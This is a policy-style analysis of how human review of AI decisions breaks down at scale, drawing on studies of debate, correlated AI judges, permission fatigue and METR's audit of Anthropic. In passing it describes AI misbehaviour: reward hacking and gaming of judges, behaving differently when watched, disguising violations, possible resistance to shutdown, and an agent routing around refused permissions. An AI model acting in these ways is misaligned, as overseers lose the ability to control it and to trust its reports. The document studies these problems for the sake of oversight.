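Suppose a government agency decides a million claims a year, somewhat more than Social Security's hearing judges decided in 2013, and a panel of human reviewers can overrule it. The agency then hands its work to an AI system, which also makes many smaller choices the agency never had the staff to make, for a total of a trillion decisions a year. The reviewers keep the same legal powers and budget. A trillion decisions a year is only about 130 times the rate at which online platforms were filing moderation decisions with the EU's database in 2026.

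AI systems already work too fast for any group of human readers to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI set groups of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little human supervision, to work on a famous unsolved problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that solved it had roughly 10,000 agents running at once, and that the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that AI models write in. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports the company's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

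Reading all of that text would take 6.5 million hours, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Paying readers $50 an hour would cost $325 million, more than 20 times the price of the work itself.

These numbers measure activity, though, not consequential decisions, since nobody lost a benefit or a licence because of a message between two agents. The effort also ended in a single proof, which a computer program checked step by step, so nobody had to read the messages to find out whether the result was right.

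### The same reviewers, a million times the work

The reviewers in the example can examine 10,000 decisions a year. If each decision takes an hour, that is a year's work for five people working 2,000 hours each.

| Decisions a year | Review rate with 10,000 reviews | Full-time reviewers needed for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 5 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 500 |
| 10 billion | 1 in a million | 50,000 |
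| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 5 million |

Restoring a 1% review rate at a trillion decisions a year would take 10 billion reviews, which is why the last row lists 5 million reviewers. Even at 36 seconds per review, it would take 50,000 people. If review capacity stayed fixed, the review rate would be about 200 times lower than the share of moderation decisions that reach the EU's dispute bodies.

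At $50 an hour, 5 million reviewers would cost $500 billion a year. But reviewing 1% of decisions adds only 50 cents to the cost of each decision, however many there are. That is negligible for a disability claim but absurdly expensive for choosing which of two emails to answer first, so whether anyone could afford to keep the old rate depends on what the extra decisions are about.

### Common faults and rare ones

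Review can still find common faults when the review rate is very low. As with a court reading an agency's files, the chance of finding such a fault depends on the number of decisions reviewed, not the share. Suppose the system ignores a certain kind of medical evidence, which spoils 0.1% of its decisions. Reviewers who examine 10,000 decisions at random can expect to see about ten examples, and the chance that they see none is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

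As the volume of decisions grows, a fixed number of bad ones becomes much harder to find because they make up a smaller share of the total.

| What is wrong | Chance of finding an example among 1 million decisions | Chance among 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in 0.1% of decisions | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 bad decisions in total | 63% | 1 in a million |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 bad decisions, the reviewers would have to examine about 3% of the system's decisions, or 30 billion.

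The same problem makes a clean result less reassuring. If reviewers find no examples of a fault in 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 0.03% of all decisions. That limit is about 300 cases if the AI makes a million decisions, but about 300 million if it makes a trillion.

How much this matters depends on the harm each bad decision does. If the 100 decisions each wrongly refuse someone $1,000, the total loss is $100,000, and few people would want to spend billions on finding them. But if one of them cuts off power to a hospital, even one such case is unacceptable, and although somebody would certainly report it, they would do so only after the power had failed.

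Complaints can lead reviewers to rare errors that random checks would miss, but there would be too many complaints to review. Even if people complained about only one decision in a million, the panel would receive a million complaints a year and could examine 1% of them.

### Correcting individual errors

Reviewers could correct almost none of the individual errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the largest share of errors they could fix (r / e) would fall from 100% at a million decisions to 0.0001% at a trillion.

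People would not necessarily be worse off. At the invented agency in the first section, 9.94% of decisions stayed wrong even after review. An AI system with a 5% error rate and no review would leave about half as many claimants with a wrong decision. More accurate decisions could therefore easily outweigh the loss of such limited review. Claimants would still lose the chance to have a person look at an outcome they thought was wrong, which many people value even when it rarely changes the result.

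The panel could also review a random sample of decisions to measure the error rate. With a sample of 10,000, it could estimate a 5% error rate to within about half a percentage point, whether the system made a million decisions or a trillion. But this would take time away from people who had appealed, so a court that had to answer every appeal could not do it.

### One ruling for every copy

Of the purposes of review, settling rules could survive best, and it might even improve. In the earlier example, officials applied a court's benefits ruling to only about 6,500 of the 8,000 claims it clearly settled. An AI system's operators can install the same change in every copy on the same day. If every copy then applied the ruling wherever it was clear, the ruling would govern all 8,000 claims.

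That result depends on the system generalising the ruling as the reviewers intended. Suppose they find that the system wrongly refused a claim because a doctor's letter had no date, although the date appeared elsewhere in the file, and the operator retrains the system on this ruling. The system could learn several lessons that fit this one case. It might learn to search the file for missing dates but not for other missing details. It might learn to search for any missing detail, as the reviewers intended. Or it might learn that missing details don't matter, and start approving claims with no evidence.

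A badly learned correction could therefore do more harm than the original mistake. If the ruling applies to 2% of a trillion decisions and the system misapplies it in one of every hundred of those, the result is 200 million errors. The reviewers could find a problem that common by sampling the affected decisions after the change, and they could ask the operator to test the new version on old files before releasing it. They would be much less likely to notice errors confined to a few unusual situations.

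The number of rulings needed is also uncertain. A few dozen a year could govern a huge volume of decisions, as a supreme court's do, if the extra decisions mostly repeat the same questions. But if an AI system working in thousands of new areas raises new questions as fast as it makes decisions, the rulings will fall behind as badly as the corrections. The operator must also be willing to apply a ruling beyond the case that produced it, which the Australian department behind Robodebt was unwilling to do.

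### Do penalties matter to an AI system?

The chance of review can also deter a delegate from breaking rules, but this effect looks very weak at this scale. If one decision in 100 million is reviewed, the penalty would have to be more than 100 million times the gain from breaking a rule to outweigh it. Penalties may also have no effect on an AI system, whatever their size.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines whether the methods people use to control human agents, such as employees and company directors, would work on AI agents. The law can use fines, prison and disgrace on human agents because they usually care about money, freedom and reputation. An AI agent pursues whatever its designers built it to pursue, which by default needn't include any of these.

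Kolt thinks that giving AI agents humanlike interests might make matters worse. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, which is the problem the law of agency exists to control. One that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Even an agent that doesn't resist may be hard to switch off if an important service depends on it.

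Penalties also address the wrong problem when an AI fails because it lacks ability. If an AI customer service agent misstates a company's policy because it has never met the situation before, a threat won't help it find the right answer. Human officials make such mistakes too, but fear of punishment can lead them to slow down, ask a colleague or reread the manual.

Kolt's second article, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), is about AI agents that outperform people at most tasks. Kolt adds there that companies may not want to build in sanctions that could lose them business, and that people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are.

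Penalizing the company that runs the system would partly solve these problems, because companies respond to penalties. The company cares about the chance that reviewers will find a fault anywhere in the system's work. If a fault affects 0.1% of decisions, 10,000 random reviews have a more than 99.99% chance of finding it, so a penalty only slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter the company. If a fault affects 100 decisions in a trillion, the chance is one in a million. Penalties would give companies a strong reason to remove common faults but hardly any reason to look for rare ones, unless the rare ones caused harm that victims would notice and trace back to the companies.

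### Building in respect for the law

Human officials mostly follow rules that they accept as their own standards, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view. Kolt considers whether designers could give AI agents a similar attitude. Such agents would comply even when nobody was likely to check, and they might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording.

Kolt uses an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier to show why the purpose of rules matters. Someone gives an AI system all the world's financial information and laws, then tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that nobody has thought of, including some that people could not understand and so would never notice. Penalties would not prevent this, because using a loophole breaks no rule. A system that also followed the purpose of the rules would avoid many of these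 loopholes.

This approach is attractive for the overloaded panel because it doesn't depend on the review rate, but whether it can work is an open question. Kolt reports that researchers have improved AI agents' legal compliance in some tests simply by telling them to obey the relevant law. However, an agent could score well because it treats the law as binding or because it has learned how to pass the test. AI agents have repeatedly found shortcuts that earn a good score without achieving what the test was meant to measure.

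The panel's random checks would provide some evidence of how the system behaved in ordinary use. They would provide the least evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, where a real commitment to the law would matter most.

### How an AI delegate differs from an official

Many of the earlier lessons come from studies of large groups of people who work separately, but an AI system's mistakes are likely to follow a different pattern. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. Typically, about ten will misread it, and about 1% of decisions under the rule will be wrong. If one AI system with the same 1% chance of misreading the rule makes all the decisions, there is a 99% chance that it makes no mistakes of this kind and a 1% chance that it gets every decision wrong. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the AI system's errors happen all at once.

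Reviewers would find such a total failure with their first check. But a system that makes a trillion decisions a year makes about 2.7 billion a day. If the new rule applied to 1% of them and a week passed before anyone checked a decision under it, the system would already have made about 190 million wrong decisions.

Using systems from several suppliers might not spread the risk much. Kolt expects most AI agents to be built on a handful of underlying models, because the best models noticeably outperform the rest. Agents that seem unrelated could then share the same values and faults, which Kolt calls a "legal monoculture". They would also be poor at catching one another's mistakes. On a panel of three human judges, one may dissent and alert a higher court, but three copies of the same model are likely to make the same error without dissent.

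An AI delegate's records could make it easier to oversee than an official. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt points out that an AI agent can automatically keep detailed records of what it does, and that its developers can read the intermediate steps it writes down while planning. They can also run experiments that would be impossible with people, since no one can make a judge forget a case and decide it again. For example, a reviewer who suspects age discrimination could resubmit 1,000 old claims with only the claimant's age changed and count how many results differ.

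Reviewers would still have to read complete records, and 10,000 hours a year would cover only a tiny part of them. The records are most useful when reviewers already know what to search for, as Australia did when it identified the debts that relied on averaged income, and less useful when a capable agent has disguised its violations. Kolt warns that very advanced agents might avoid obvious breaches of the law while committing others that people can't readily detect.

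Fewer people may also complain. When an official refuses someone a benefit, that person at least gets a letter saying so. If an AI system ranks a job application slightly lower, or quotes one customer a slightly higher price, that person may never learn that a decision was made about them. Hidden errors already reduce appeals against human agencies, and far more errors would stay hidden if an AI made many small, invisible choices.

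An AI delegate may recognise when someone is examining it and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### When several checks depend on one ability

Human institutions usually have more than one form of oversight, so a weakness in one doesn't have to be disastrous. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this protection would fail if an AI system with legal authority became far more capable than the people overseeing it.

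Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts. Transparency means outsiders can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means it has to justify its decisions to someone, and sanctions are the consequences if it performs badly. Answerability and sanctions still work when transparency is poor. A central bank's internal reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators with economists on their staff can compare inflation with the bank's target, question its governor and eventually replace its leaders.

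All of these checks rely on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If overseers can't follow an AI system's reasoning, they can't interpret its records or tell a good justification from a bad one. They also can't be sure that the system won't evade a sanction. Rost concludes that the three parts of accountability would then weaken together.

As a hypothetical example, if three independent checks each missed a serious fault 20% of the time, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all depended on the same ability and failed in the same cases, all three would miss it 20% of the time, 25 times as often.

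Rost is concerned with the capacity to judge a more capable agent, whereas review capacity in this report is the number of decisions a panel can review. A panel might be able to understand every decision but not have time to read them all, or have enough time but not understand what it reads. But a shortage of time could also make the checks fail together. If the same five people have to read the records, question the operator and decide on sanctions, a large increase in decisions will leave them less time for all three jobs.

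One objection to Rost is that the conclusion follows from the definitions. The standards come from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and contest how they are governed, and Rost applies them to a system defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks mostly meet the standard for accountability, while a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails the one for legitimacy. This is a fair defence of the standards, but it doesn't show how likely an AI system is to be impossible to understand. Rost accepts that the problem would be far less serious if the system's reasoning were hidden but understandable, because better tools might then reveal it.

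People can also sometimes check a result they could not have produced. OpenAI says it took 17 hours to turn the fluid-flow proof into a form that a computer could verify, and then to verify it. Nobody needed to match the agents' mathematical ability to be confident that each step followed from the last. Few official decisions allow a check like this, since no program can prove that a witness told the truth or that a parent is fit to look after a child. Rost's argument is therefore most persuasive for decisions that depend on judgement.

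### Are most of the decisions trivial?

The best reply to the trillion-decision example is that hardly any of those decisions would deserve a review. An official who handles a disability claim also makes hundreds of small choices, such as which page to read first, and nobody counts them in the agency's review rate. Counting every step an AI system takes but only an official's final rulings makes the AI look far worse supervised than it is. AI agents can also create more agents to help with a task, so the count can rise even when nothing changes for anyone outside the system.

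If only one in a million of the trillion decisions has serious consequences, that leaves a million serious decisions. The agency's 10,000 reviews would cover 1% of them, the same share as before it adopted AI. This is a good reason not to measure lost oversight by raw counts of AI activity.

The reply assumes, however, that someone can pick out the important decisions. Suppose a sorting method catches all one million of them but also wrongly flags one trivial decision in every 10,000, producing about 100 million false alarms. Reviewers who choose 10,000 flagged decisions at random will then review only about 99 of the million important ones, which is 0.01% instead of 1%. To produce fewer false alarms than correct flags, the method would have to wrongly flag fewer than one trivial decision in a million.

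A simple rule, such as flagging every refusal of a benefit, could do much better because it requires no judgement. But it would catch only the kinds of harm someone had thought of in advance. It could miss, for example, a decision about which documents to include in a summary, which looks trivial but can determine what the reader decides.

Trivial decisions can also add up to serious harm. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt warns that AI agents may make rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive", even if every agent obeys the law. If each of a trillion decisions a year unfairly cost someone one cent, the total annual loss would be $10 billion. Nobody would appeal over a cent, and a reviewer who examined a single decision would see little reason to overturn it.

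Kolt acknowledges that the law has faced this kind of problem for centuries with corporations and governments, and describes its record as mixed. When regulators have succeeded, they have often measured total effects, such as the amount of pollution in a river, rather than judging every act that contributed to it. Five reviewers could similarly use an AI system's records to compare outcomes across millions of people, if they knew which outcomes to compare.

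## Can AI reviewers, or limits on delegation, close the gap?

The formula r = C / V allows two ways to restore a review rate that AI has pushed down. Human reviewers can use AI systems to help them, which raises C. Or the people in charge can limit what the AI delegate decides, which lowers V, the number of decisions that need review.

### Checks that a machine can run

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities,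 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland (2026) logged many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and one independently written checker finished checking the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

People still had to check that the theorem in the files was really the Riemann hypothesis, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would also have passed. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Volunteers also ran several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so a fault in one was unlikely to let a bad proof through. All of the work was reviewed, although people had to read only a tiny part of it.

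A program can check some parts of an official decision, such as whether an appeal met its deadline or whether the sums in a benefits award add up. Once someone had decided that income averaging was unlawful, a program could have searched every Robodebt debt for it. But no program can prove that a claimant's pain is bad enough to prevent work. Two officials who disagree about which of two patients should get the last hospital bed may agree on all the facts and differ only in what they value. An AI reviewer could usefully predict which patient most people would choose, but it couldn't prove that choice correct.

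### Debate and critique

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In critique, a simpler version, one AI system answers and another looks for faults in the answer.

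Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge might need to read. In one of their procedures, a debater called Alice writes down every step of a long computation. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts the result or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of m steps, the judge reads at most

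log₂(m) + 3

bits, each a single yes-or-no value. A trillion steps would require about 43 bits, most of them used to say where the supposed error is.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob never overlooks an error. It also assumes that the question has a definite answer and that the judge can check any single step with certainty. Even if these assumptions hold, debate makes each judgement quicker without reducing the number of judgements. If it cut an hour's review to one minute, the panel in the last section could examine 600,000 decisions a year instead of 10,000, which is still a negligible share of a trillion decisions.

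Real judges do much worse than the judges in the theory. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people as judges, about 100 in each version of the experiment. The questions covered science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, a single AI "consultant" argued for one answer, which could be the false one.

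| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one-sided consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate made people more accurate, especially when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones. But after a debate, people were still wrong more than two-fifths of the time, and guessing would have been wrong half the time. They had started out worse than guessing because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, the small model Gemma got much worse, and Claude's decline was not statistically significant. An automated system that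 replaced the human judge with a weaker model might therefore lose the benefit of debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles to find out when a critic helps. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The other two pairings met neither condition, and the critic made no difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single critique, which costs much less to run than a full debate.

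The best procedure may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two AI systems work through their differences instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

Debate could do more at scale if developers used it in training, because a habit learned there affects every later decision. The danger in training is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with its judge without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%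 with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when they trained the model on the true answers.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, but it also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the debaters exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

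All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy without them. The evidence is therefore thinnest for decisions that depend on judgement, which are also the ones a proof checker can't handle.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding more AI reviewers helps much less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose an AI delegate makes a million wrong decisions and each AI reviewer misses 8% of them. If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, two reviewers will both miss 6,400 errors and three will all miss about 500. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that every reviewer shares, they will all miss at least 40,000 errors, however many reviewers are added.

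| AI reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if misses are unrelated | Errors all of them miss, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 41,667 |
| 3 | 512 | 40,069 |
| 10 | 0 | 40,000 |

With a shared blind spot, the second reviewer catches a lot and the next eight catch almost nothing more.

A reviewer built from the same model as the delegate is in an even worse position, because the delegate's mistakes are the ones that this model has already failed to notice. A reviewer that misses 8% of errors in general could miss a much larger share of these. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

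Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the errors of AI judges overlap. They asked ten judges, built from five small models, which of two responses was better, and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Their measure of how many independent judges a group is worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the answer is about 3.5. However many judges join at the same correlation, the group can never be worth more than 1 / ρ, or about five. The measure describes how much information the votes contain, so it can't predict how often a majority will be right.

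Reviewers bought from different companies may still make many of the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time in the same study, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.48 implied by the example above. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a group of six strong ones doubled the independent information, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

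Using a different model for the second review still adds something. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviewers' reported faults overlapped by 52.2% when they used the same model and by 37% to 46% when they used different ones. This comparison covers everything the reviewers reported, so it doesn't directly measure how often they missed the same fault.

Shared errors also appear in tasks that require judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and a different type of AI judge graded work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human graders who set the standard sometimes disagreed with one another.

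### Who checks the AI reviewers?

Someone has to decide which cases the AI reviewers should pass up to a person. The reviewers could send the panel in the last section only one decision in 100 million, however many look doubtful. The panel could accept more cases by spending less time on each, but the federal appeals courts' experience suggests that it would then overturn fewer wrong decisions.

In Carro and colleagues' results, people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time, while those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. But just 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold. An overseer who accepted only those judgements would have to escalate nearly three-quarters of the cases, and a quarter of the judgements accepted would still be wrong.

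People also have to check the cases that the AI reviewers don't escalate. The Integrity Committee dropped this kind of check when its chair stopped having a lawyer look at rejected complaints. One method is to plant known errors among the delegate's decisions. If the AI reviewers catch all of 300 randomly chosen planted errors, their operators can be 95% confident that the reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. The test can't cover kinds of error that nobody has thought of. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. If an AI model from the same family as the judges produces those examples, they may miss the same mistakes.

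The company that sets the threshold also has different interests from the people its decisions affect. It pays for every case it escalates and for every hour its AI agents spend waiting. If it sets the threshold too low, it accepts too many doubtful verdicts, and the wrong ones harm other people. A company that chooses the threshold alone is in much the same position as an agency that decides which of its own actions count as rules.

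### How people respond to frequent requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before they delete a file, send a message or spend money, so their users already act as reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything. The study covers only reported problems, so it can't show how often users approve harmful actions.

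*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second had a model review the actions for them. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

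The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they gave the weakest protection. The group using them blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who considered every action and 54% for automated review. People in that group mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the agent then asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

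This result doesn't fit the simplest account of approval fatigue, in which more requests lead to worse decisions, because the people who received the most requests blocked the most. But eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in other ways. The result does show that people often approve actions they should refuse, even when requests are fairly infrequent. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so a company shouldn't treat them as evidence that users trust its agent.

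Giving reviewers better information might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, using one of four displays. One display links the current request to what the agent has already done. This could matter because an agent may have permission to read a customer list, copy it into a file and send a file to a supplier, steps that are harmless individually but together leak the list.

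### METR at Anthropic

Outside organisations can check whether a company's own oversight is good enough, but they may depend on the company for their evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That staffing amounts to roughly 1,100 hours of work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

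In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's word.

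The agreement did allow METR to state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, report whether its findings depended on that material, and disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Removals on this scale are also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

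Unlike an inspector general, METR has no legal right to see records and needs a company's consent each time. A company that disliked METR's findings could choose not to invite it back. AI reviewers would not remove this dependence, because they too can examine only the records the company gives them.

### Letting the delegate decide less

The alternative to more review is to give the AI system fewer decisions that need it, for example by letting it act alone only when people can undo the result or when little is at stake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that sort an agent's actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much damage a mistake would do. Fixed rules block the dangerous actions and allow the safe ones, and a person decides the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes a similar but smaller measure, showing users in permission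 requests whether an action can be undone.

The main drawback is that many valuable decisions, such as those made in an emergency, are hard to reverse. Sorting actions also takes effort, and mistakes either block useful work or let harmful work through. An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake in time. Robodebt's refunds, for example, came too late to undo all the harm. Limits on single actions also do little to stop harmless steps from adding up to something harmful.

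A second approach reserves certain decisions for people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that regulators don't consider a token human check enough to satisfy the GDPR. The person checking must have the authority to overrule the automated decision and the knowledge to weigh the evidence.

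Having people make decisions themselves is expensive. If an agency with a million claims refused 40% of them and required an hour of a person's time for every refusal, it would need 200 full-time staff, who would cost $20 million a year at $50 an hour. The agency might save money by having the AI system prepare each refusal for a person to sign, but people tend to trust a system that is usually right. The World Economic Forum's article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they had the information to catch the fault. People who only check an AI system's work also lose the skill they need to check it. The article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without autopilot. Reserved decisions would provide some of that practice if people made them from the start instead of signing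 drafts.

Someone also has to write the list in advance, and operators can work around it. A company could describe a decision as advice, or split it into steps that each look too small to be on the list.

The third and bluntest limit is a cap on volume. If reviewers can examine C decisions a year and the law requires them to review at least a fraction r, the delegate may make no more than C / r decisions a year. With 10,000 reviews and a 1% minimum, the cap would be a million decisions. Social Security set a similar limit for human judges in the early 2010s, when it began capping the number of new cases assigned to each hearing judge, at first at 1,200 a year. A volume cap differs from the slowdown in AI development that some were calling for when AP (2026) reported METR's findings about Anthropic. A slowdown would delay new models without limiting how many decisions existing ones make.

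A cap guarantees the review rate, but in the trillion-decision example, the agency would have to give up 999,999 of every million decisions that the AI system could have made. Many of those would have been trivial, but if the cap also covered benefit claims, claimants would wait longer for an answer, and a backlog of claims would replace the backlog of reviews. A cap also works only if everyone counts decisions the same way, because an operator close to the limit could otherwise combine a hundred choices into one "decision".

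All three limits make an AI system slower or more expensive, so competition will tend to loosen them. For a business that makes millions of cheap decisions, reviewing 1% of them at an extra 50 cents per decision made could wipe out the profit, while a rival that reviews nothing avoids the cost. Users add to this pressure when they turn off permission requests, and suppliers respond. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, for example, the coding tool Claude Code gained an automatic mode partly to reduce approval fatigue. Removing pointless requests may improve safety if people then pay attention to the ones that remain.

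A law that applies to every company in a country removes most of the advantage of cutting back on review there. Companies elsewhere could still operate without the limit, and governments that worry about falling behind may hesitate to impose one. Public agencies don't compete the way companies do, but a shortage of money can also push them to cut back on review, as it may have done when Michigan automated its fraud decisions. To enforce any of these limits, a regulator would have to see how many decisions an AI system makes and what effects they have. That requires a legal right to the kind of records that METR saw only with Anthropic's permission.
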